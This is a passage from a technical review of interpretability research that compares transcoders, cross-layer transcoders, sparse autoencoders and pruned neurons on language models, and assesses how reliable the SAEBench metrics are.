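On Pythia-160M, switching from an autoencoder to a plain transcoder accounts for nearly all of the gain in interpretability, but increases the model's loss slightly more. Adding the skip path then reduces the loss and barely changes the interpretability scores. On Pythia-410M, the skip transcoder and the autoencoder increase the loss by similar amounts, and the skip transcoder scores 11 points higher on both fuzzing and detection. Across the widths and values of k tested on Pythia-160M, both kinds of transcoder generally score higher than autoencoders of similar accuracy, and their descriptions remain more accurate for weak activations.

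On Pythia-160M, raising k from 32 to 64 increased the plain transcoder's effect on the loss from 1.23% to 1.46%, although more active latents should have reduced it. The plain transcoder may not have trained well in that run.

Transcoders did not consistently do better on the other tests. On sparse probing, skip transcoders beat autoencoders at five of six layers in Pythia-160M and four of seven in Llama, but did worse at all three Gemma layers with results for both. Autoencoders had lower absorption at 11 of the 18 layers tested across the three models. The rates varied widely, often with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. At one Llama layer the autoencoder scored 0.1% and the skip transcoder 52.0%, while at another the scores were 80.7% and 4.7%. Paulo and colleagues did not expect transcoders to reduce absorption, because changing the target does not remove the pressure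 for sparsity. Adding a Matryoshka loss to a transcoder might help.

### What makes the comparison unequal

A transcoder's latents fire according to the MLP's input, while an MLP-output autoencoder's latents fire according to its output. Interpretability scores depend only on when a latent fires, so this difference could change them regardless of what each model is trained to reconstruct. Dunefsky and colleagues controlled for this by comparing transcoders with autoencoders on MLP inputs, and found little difference in interpretability. Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders on MLP outputs, and found that transcoders scored much higher. Part of that advantage may therefore come from reading the MLP's input, though the studies also differ in activation functions, scoring methods and sample sizes, which could explain why their results differ. Adding an autoencoder on MLP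 inputs to the larger study would test whether the input matters.

An MLP-output autoencoder and a transcoder both reconstruct the MLP's output, so their FVUs are comparable with each other but not with that of a residual-stream autoencoder, which has a different target. Paulo and colleagues could not run SAEBench's unlearning and concept-removal tests on transcoders because those tests assume that the latents contain all the information at a position, while a transcoder needs to represent only what the MLP adds.

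The autoencoders in Paulo and colleagues' Gemma experiments were probably a poor baseline. They explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67–82% for the skip transcoders, whereas on Pythia-160M the two designs were within a few points of each other at most layers. The skip transcoder's threefold advantage in loss on Gemma therefore deserves less weight than the Pythia results.

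Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Gemma 2 2B. At a given L0, their plain transcoders raised the loss more than their MLP-output autoencoders did. They suggest that Gemma's gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the input together, may be harder to imitate than GPT-2's, and that JumpReLU or other training details may have helped the autoencoders more.

*DifFRACT* (2026) makes a more closely matched comparison in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. At three blocks, it compares transcoders with autoencoders that have identical architecture and training, and both reconstruct the MLP's output. In all six combinations of block and stream, transcoders had a similar or modestly better tradeoff between error and L0. This suggests that the change of task reduces accuracy only slightly when everything else is equal, but results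 from an image model are weak evidence about Gemma.

### A test with known directions

None of these experiments can show whether the latents match the units the model uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose units are known. It has five layers and 256-dimensional activations, and was trained on TinyStories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions.

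The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. In an automated test where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

The researchers trained transcoders and MLP-output autoencoders on the middle layer, with 8,192 latents each. For every neuron, they found the decoder direction most similar to the neuron's output direction, and then averaged the cosine similarities. They repeated each setting with three random seeds:

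| Setting | Transcoder error | Autoencoder error | Transcoder similarity | Autoencoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.0094 | 0.0358 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0681 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.0099 | 0.0451 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.0361 | 0.0528 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder had lower normalised squared error and higher similarity in every setting. A dictionary of random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so the autoencoders found some of the structure. Even the best transcoder fell well short of a perfect match.

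Korznikov and colleagues find this surprising, because the autoencoder is given the output it has to reconstruct and the transcoder isn't. They argue that an autoencoder can reconstruct outputs from convenient directions that have little to do with how the MLP produced them. A transcoder has to predict the right output from each input, which rules out many of these solutions.

That is plausible, but in one respect the transcoder has the easier task. With k = 8, a transcoder that copied the MLP's weights would have no error. An autoencoder with the correct decoder would still have to identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping directions make up a 256-dimensional sum, and a single linear encoder cannot do that without interference. Results from the other settings partly weaken this objection, since a transcoder with a different k or sparsity rule cannot copy the MLP exactly and still outperforms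 the autoencoder. But its encoder receives the same input as the MLP's neurons and detects patterns in the same way.

An ordinary MLP has no rule that keeps only eight neurons, and its output may not be a sum of a few meaningful directions. The test also rewards matching individual neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that many transcoder latents do this in ordinary models too. The test is good evidence that output reconstruction alone can miss the directions a layer uses, even when a sparse solution exists, but much weaker evidence about how large the transcoder's advantage is in a typical model.

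Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. About 150 of the sparse layer's neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron represented. Training both designs on this dense copy would be a more realistic test, and the sparse units behind it would still be known.

### Weighting latents by how often they fire

Average interpretability scores usually count every latent equally, although some fire thousands of times as often as others. Suppose 999 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.90, but weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers it to 0.77. The weighted average is closer to what a person reading a circuit would see, because it describes a latent picked from those active on a token rather than one picked at random from the whole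 dictionary.

Quirke and colleagues found a case where weighting scores by frequency changed the ranking. They wanted to prevent latents from carrying unrelated information in their weak activations, so they replaced every positive activation with 1. On the small language model SmolLM2-135M, these binary skip transcoders had fuzzing scores at least as high as ordinary skip transcoders at every layer and every k tested. When the scores were weighted by frequency, the binary versions often scored lower.

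The reason was a group of latents that fired very often. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these latents. The binary versions also raised the language model's loss more, and the researchers don't recommend them for most purposes.

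The reversal did not appear in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, though that experiment used only one seed. Weighting lowered the fuzzing score from 0.880 to 0.801 for the binary version and from 0.779 to 0.658 for the ordinary one, so the binary version still scored higher.

Paulo and colleagues did not weight their scores. Their transcoders had somewhat fewer very frequent latents than their autoencoders, so weighting would probably not remove the transcoders' lead, but this needs checking.

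Weighted scores also need a sample that includes the latents that fire often. If 20 of 30,000 latents fire on a large share of tokens, a random sample of 100 latents has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Picking random tokens and then a random active latent on each works better. With TopK, the plain average of these latents' scores estimates the weighted average.

A latent can score well even when its description doesn't accurately predict when it fires. One binary latent for words such as "search" and "looking" had perfect fuzzing and detection scores, yet it failed to fire on several uses of "search". The negative examples were random passages, few of which would have contained the word, so the test didn't detect these failures. Including passages that fit the description but don't activate the latent would reveal them.

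## Replacing a model's layers: cross-layer transcoders and pruned neurons

With a transcoder for every MLP, researchers can trace a computation from the prompt to the output. The resulting graphs are often long, because similar latents fire in one layer after another. A cross-layer transcoder can replace these repeated latents with a single latent that writes to many layers. Anthropic researchers proposed the design in 2024, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used it to trace circuits in an 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

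### One latent, many outputs

Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer. It has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

```
a_l = JumpReLU(W_l x_l)
ŷ_l = sum over j ≤ l of D(j→l) a_j
```

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l contains the latent activations there, and ŷ_l is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. The matrix D(j→l) contains the directions that latents from layer j write to layer l. For example, the predicted output of the third MLP is the sum of contributions from latents in layers 1, 2 and 3.

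Because an early latent affects many outputs, all the layers have to train together:

```
loss = sum over layers of ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖²  +  λ · sum over latents of tanh(c · a · ‖d‖)
```

In the penalty, a is a latent's activation and ‖d‖ is the norm of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. The constant c sets how quickly the tanh levels off.

A cross-layer transcoder for a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, compared with L for per-layer transcoders. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, that is 666 matrices instead of 36. With 32,768 latents per layer and activations of 4,096 dimensions, the cross-layer transcoder has about 94 billion parameters, including its encoders, while a set of per-layer transcoders with as many latents has about 10 billion.

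### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To remove easy cases, Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

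The replacement model disagrees with the original too often to explain it well, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly, but it can still reach that output by different steps.

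With these values held fixed, one latent's contribution to another is linear, as with per-layer transcoders. The direct weight between two latents is now the dot product of the later latent's encoder direction with the sum of the earlier latent's decoder directions for the layers in between.

An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents that promote their first letters, and these promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

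Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Two scores measure how often this happens. Both start from the absolute values of each node's incoming edge weights, scaled to add up to 1.

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens without starting at an error node.
- The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from anything other than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

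Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error, and that latent gets half of its input from the prompt and half from an error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the latent by 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67.

The replacement score also depends on path length. If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 regardless of length, but the replacement score is 0.81 for two steps and 0.66 for four. A design that shortens paths can therefore raise its replacement score without reconstructing any layer better.

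### The advantage over per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. The cross-layer design did better on every measure, including reconstruction, automated interpretability and agreement with the original model's output. It also improved the graph scores more than any other change they tried. Matching the number of latents favours the cross-layer design, though, because each of its latents has many more decoder weights.

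On one example prompt, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, while their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. On another, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths could explain much of the gap in replacement scores, but two prompts are too few to confirm this.

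For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers. The cross-layer graph reduced them to latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and prevents the path from breaking when one transcoder in the chain lacks the relevant latent.

### Does the transcoder skip real steps?

Ameisen and colleagues pointed out a risk in the same example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and they then reinforced each other. The simpler cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so it misdescribes the language model if the model does work that way.

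*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small network whose computation is known. The network checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. With enough pressure for sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table from the four inputs to both outputs, so a graph built from them would omit the second step. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the second step.

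The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers. Its joined vector has length 2, while four separate latents, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. The single latent's penalty is therefore half as large while the tanh is roughly linear, and a quarter as large once the tanh has levelled off. Under TopK, it takes up one place instead of four. The single latent has the same advantage whether the four layers repeat one computation or carry out successive steps of a longer one.

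The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical for most of what a language model computes. The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers.

The two designs also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 2B recites the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent latents and suggested pure memorization. The interventions are good evidence that the verb latents affect the output, but nobody knows the model's true circuit,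 so this case cannot show which graph is closer to it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related finding from two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but call the finding preliminary. A latent that correctly combines the work of several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so the correlation doesn't establish whether the connections are faithful.

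Ameisen and colleagues hoped that varied training data, and the requirement to match every layer's output, would limit the problem. They also tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. When they perturbed an activation, the resulting changes one layer later in the original model and its corrected replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries did somewhat worse. The tests therefore support short links in a graph better than long ones, where skipping is most likely.

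One possible remedy is to let each latent write only to its own layer and the next four. This would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the number of decoder matrices for a 36-layer model from 666 to 170. Another is to sum the decoder lengths layer by layer in the penalty, which removes the discount. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, that change made little difference to how L0 varied between layers.

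### Sharing one budget across the layers

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, which makes TopK's fixed L0 attractive. But giving every layer the same k ignores that some layers are harder to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a single budget of active latents for each token and selects them from all layers together.

The method ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the norm of their concatenated decoder vectors. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it keeps the top 360 across all 36 layers, whereas ordinary TopK keeps 10 in each layer. It resembles BatchTopK but shares the budget of active latents across layers instead of tokens, so it needs no threshold after training.

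Zhuo and colleagues trained four designs on 3.2 billion tokens, with 32,768 latents per layer. They measured the graph scores on 100 prompts:

| Design | L0 over all layers | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
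| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The comparison with Per-Layer TopK is the cleanest, because only the selection rule differs. Sharing the budget lowered the FVU by 0.57 points. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. The hardest layers, 15 to 19, improved by 1.3 to 1.6 points, while the largest loss was 2.2 points, in layer 35. The replacement score rose by 0.04, a more noticeable gain. Repeated runs would help show how much of the change in FVU or replacement score is due to chance.

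The large gap to JumpReLU is weaker evidence. Zhuo and colleagues trained this baseline themselves, using a quadratic L0 penalty instead of the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues had used. They aimed for an L0 of 360, but the penalty weakens near its target and the run stalled at 452. The JumpReLU transcoder also had 41% dead latents, which left it with a much smaller usable dictionary than its competitors. The result shows that JumpReLU can be hard to train in this setting, but not how a well-tuned JumpReLU transcoder would compare.

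BatchTopK had the lowest error in training, but its FVU rose by about two points once thresholds replaced batch selection. Zhuo and colleagues estimated a threshold for each latent by averaging its smallest surviving activation over many batches. Batches in which the latent never fired were left out of the average, so rare latents got thresholds that were too high, and L0 fell from 360 to 289. Bussmann and colleagues described a version with one threshold for the whole dictionary, which would avoid this bias, but Zhuo and colleagues did not report testing it.

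A fixed number of active latents also simplifies computation, because the decoder can skip the inactive ones. On 128 GPUs, a training step fell from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds, making training 2.9 times as fast. Dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs alone made training 1.9 times as fast, and skipping inactive latents accounted for the rest. These figures are not a comparison with JumpReLU. JumpReLU transcoders can also skip inactive latents, but only after L0 has fallen far enough during training.

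The shared budget makes some layers harder to study. Most layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active latents per token, but the last layer averaged only 0.9. Early layers had more than expected from their low error, such as 13.8 in layer 3, probably because their latents can write to every later layer. The budget therefore shifts towards the latents that can most easily skip steps, which the replacement score cannot detect. A fixed budget of 10 per layer may be better for studying how the last layers determine the next word, and it also reconstructs those layers more accurately.

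### Do late layers need transcoders?

Transcoders rest on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues supported this assumption by zeroing all neurons below a threshold, which gave much worse results than either kind of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons do considerably better with some preparation, and that many latents are close copies of neurons.

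In the models studied, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one from a "gate" direction in the MLP's input and one from an "up" direction. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the pruning method treats the two signs as separate units. When strongly active, each unit responds to roughly one direction, the sum or difference of the gate and up directions. It therefore has an encoder and a decoder direction, as a latent does. Keeping only the most active units, about 50 per layer, turns the MLP into a sparse network without training.

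Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, with a required cosine similarity of 0.7, these neuron-aligned latents made up between 14% and 59% of the active latents in the second half of the model. The share was above half in seven of the 13. Some examples show how much it varies:

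| Model and transcoder | First half of the layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, low L0 | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, low L0 | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,768 latents | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 43% | 35% |

These latents are a much smaller part of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. With a looser cut-off of 0.6, they make up 38% to 83% of firings two thirds of the way through each model.

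Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in random seed to find out which latents training learns reliably. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 9,800, and 78% of these were neuron-aligned. Two dictionaries of a million latents shared only 22,000, close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons provide. Making a TopK transcoder much wider therefore added few latents that a second run would also find.

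With JumpReLU, by contrast, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents recurred between seeds, but only 13,000 latents were neuron-aligned. The claim that only neuron-aligned latents are stable is therefore too strong for transcoders in general, though Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the remaining stable latents. Part of the instability may come from how the TopK transcoders were trained, because the TopK latents that matched no neuron had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, while most live JumpReLU latents had moved away from theirs.

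A separate test compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder. At layer 22, the two patterns of change had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-aligned latents alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. This matters for circuit tracing, which tries to follow how a change in one place affects another. The test covered only small changes, so the other latents might still predict the effects of larger ones.

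### Better predictions from worse reconstructions

Pruned neurons alone replace an MLP badly. In Gemma 3 4B, their FVU was above 1, worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected this by training a linear map on each layer's pruned output. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions then fell below that of transcoders, both in Gemma 3 4B and in the other models they tested. The FVU remained higher than the transcoders'.

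This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions. But the comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence and the transcoders had no matching finetune. Giving the transcoders a short finetune like Karvonen's would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

Adding a linear path from the layer's input lowered the neurons' FVU further, but it is unclear by how much. The main text describes the gap with transcoders as partly closed, while an appendix places transcoders between the neurons with and without this path. If the appendix is right, neurons with the path can outperform transcoders on both measures.

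Neurons are easiest to interpret when they fire strongly. In one test, a language model received ten examples for each of two units and had to identify which unit a further example belonged to. It did about as well on neurons as on latents when given only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse on neurons when the examples came from the whole range of activation.

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the unit that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of phrases when the units came from a transcoder and for none when they were neurons. The benefit depends heavily on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka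 transcoder and 2.6% for a plain TopK one.

### Choosing a basis for tracing

In early layers, or for a concept as specific as a phrase, a wide transcoder is worth the resources it requires. At most a third of the latents in the early part of the attribution graphs were neuron-aligned, so neurons are a poor substitute there. The plain TopK version did badly, so it makes sense to check first that a transcoder has latents for the required kind of concept.

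In later layers, pruned neurons are a reasonable place to start, because they need no dictionary and do not change with the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 per layer and labelling the two signs separately. They traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had located the computation in 28 neurons of one layer. Most of the relevant latents in three transcoders matched these neurons, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so a transcoder would have added little to the explanation.

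Transcoders in late layers still help when a neuron mixes several meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active at layer 22. The transcoder's latents each combined two to four neurons, and some of these latents responded specifically to "red".

Neither transcoders nor pruned neurons consistently get higher replacement scores. At an L0 between 10 and 100, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

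A cross-layer transcoder gives the shortest graph of a computation that spans many layers, which makes it useful for an overview. It is a weaker basis for claims about the order of steps, such as whether a model works out an intermediate result or recalls the answer directly. A second graph built from per-layer transcoders can reveal steps that the first one left out. The open library *circuit-tracer* supports both kinds of transcoder.

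An intervention can then test whether such a step matters. In the Qwen-3 study of "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" latents while holding all other latents fixed. The effect on the article was much weaker than when the other latents could respond, so part of the effect must pass through intermediate latents. A graph with only a direct link from "accountant" to "an" would leave out this indirect path.

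None of these bases explains attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the cross-layer graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information acted through the attention patterns, which a different dictionary would not explain either.

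## Comparing architectures on language models: SAEBench and its reliability

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the designs they compared. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test the designs on equal terms. They trained more than 200 autoencoders on the same data, in the same order, and scored them on eight metrics. In May 2026, an audit by one of SAEBench's authors found two of these metrics unreliable. This removes part of the support for SAEBench's best-known result, the success of the Matryoshka design.

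### The autoencoders and the eight metrics

The seven designs are ReLU (with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe), gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka with BatchTopK, and P-annealing, a ReLU design whose L1 penalty gradually becomes more like L0 during training. The team trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs with a sparsity penalty can miss these targets, and the results cover L0 from about 20 to 1,000. The autoencoders read the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and each trained on 500 million tokens.

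Six of the eight metrics come from earlier work:

- Loss recovered, plotted against L0, measures fidelity.
- Automated interpretability is a detection test, in which a language model predicts from a latent's description which of 14 passages activate it. Ten of the passages are random, so always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time for a rarely active latent.
- Sparse probing trains a classifier on the one, two or five latents most relevant to a concept. It covers 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession.
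- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can edit one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The score is the average of success at the edit and preservation of the other facts.
- The absorption metric is a version of the first-letter test that also counts partial absorption and works at every layer.
- Unlearning sets biology-related latents to negative values and measures how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology. It only accepts settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

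The other two are spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the removal tests from the Matryoshka experiments. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues developed both from a method for removing bias from classifiers (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, 2024). Each tests whether a small group of latents contains all of one concept and little of any other.

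SCR starts with biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A linear classifier trained on them to recognise professions also learns to use gender. The researchers then find the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, using this score:

```
importance = (d · p) × (mean activation on one gender − mean on the other)
```

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and p is the gender classifier's weight vector. The researchers set the most important latents to zero and test the profession classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession:

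```
SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before)
      / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)
```

If the biased classifier is right on 70% of these biographies, an unbiased one is right on 95%, and removing the gender latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 85%, SCR is (85 − 70)/(95 − 70), or 0.6. The score is lower if gender is spread over too many latents or if the gender latents also contain information about professions.

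TPP doesn't need correlated labels. The researchers train a classifier for each of several classes, remove the latents most important to one of them, and compare the damage:

```
TPP = mean fall in accuracy for the intended class
      − mean fall in accuracy for the other classes
```

If removing the "accountant" latents lowers accuracy by 20 points for accountants and 5 points for the other professions, the difference contributes 0.15 to the score.

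For both metrics, the researchers add back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error after the removal, so that only the chosen latents change. SAEBench's main results come from removing 20 latents, few enough for a person to reasonably inspect by hand.

### How the designs ranked

The architectures differed most clearly on Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the differences mostly faded, although P-annealing and ReLU still did worse than the rest.

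Matryoshka ranked fifth on fidelity at low L0, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at an L0 between about 40 and 200. On the benchmark's website, they describe it more cautiously as "near best" on sparse probing. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often had no advantage.

ReLU scored worst on loss recovered, and every other design beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But wide ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 had the best scores on sparse probing with one latent, and ReLU was comparable to the others on unlearning. The five designs between ReLU and Matryoshka were often hard to tell apart on anything except fidelity.

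ReLU's absorption results show that a poor baseline can reverse a ranking. In SAEBench's first release, in December 2024, ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than the newer designs. After the team switched to Anthropic's improved training recipe, ReLU had the most. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier ReLU autoencoders had less absorption because many of their latents were dead.

Wider dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but increased absorption, though only slightly in Matryoshka. SCR fell with width in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka. The researchers suspect that feature splitting or absorption caused the fall. Removing 20 latents also removes a smaller share of a wider dictionary, but the fall persisted in most designs when they varied the number removed from 5 to 500. Feature splitting or absorption doesn't explain why ReLU's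 SCR also rose with width, though from a much lower level. The dictionaries all trained on the same number of tokens, so the widest may also have been further from convergence.

Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but the evidence for the advantage still comes from only one layer of one model.

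Some results had already suggested that SCR and TPP might not measure quite what they were meant to. They are supposed to test nearly the same property, but TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400, while SCR scores were usually best between 20 and 200. TPP scores were also higher for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B than for those trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because the classifiers on the random model were less accurate to start with.

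### Scoring the same autoencoder again

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether SAEBench metrics give consistent results by running them five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed. He tested every metric meant to measure overall latent quality except unlearning, along with a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He left out absorption because it diagnoses a specific fault.

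The standard deviation s of the five scores can be used to calculate the smallest reliable difference between two autoencoders' scores. If each autoencoder is scored once, the difference has a standard deviation of about s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, so the difference must exceed about 3.93s.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
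|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Standard probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

With 10 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.025, which is less than the minimum reliable difference of about 0.04 given by the same formula. Chanin considers standard probing reliable for almost any plausible comparison. That seems too generous for the one-latent version, because SAEBench's probing scores fall within a narrow range and many real gaps could be smaller than 0.035.

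RAVEL is stable only when its two parts are averaged. One part measures whether an edit succeeds, and the other measures whether it preserves other facts. Each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average varied far less, so a run that scored higher on one part evidently scored lower on the other.

### Scores during training

A measure of quality should normally improve as an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders for 1.5 billion tokens on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and the average RAVEL score all improved. But after the first 100 million tokens, TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed fell in all four autoencoders, and SCR scores with 10 latents removed fell in both BatchTopK autoencoders. In one of those two, SCR fell by 0.065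 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens.

This seems to contradict the 2024 paper, which used rising scores during training as evidence that the metrics worked, but both findings could hold if scores rise quickly at first and then decline. The 2024 paper's autoencoders trained for only about 200 million tokens and reached 85% of their SCR score in the first tenth of training. Chanin's claim that an untrained autoencoder scores higher on the metrics than a trained one is therefore too strong. In a separate test with 10 latents removed, an autoencoder with random weights scored almost exactly zero on both metrics.

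The decline could also partly reflect a real change in the latents. Karvonen and colleagues note that absorption increases with training, and absorption makes concepts harder to isolate. With 10 latents removed, SCR fell in the BatchTopK autoencoders but not in the Matryoshka ones, as expected if absorption contributed to the decline. The training results are therefore a reason to suspect SCR, but not enough to show that it is wrong.

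### Agreement with known features

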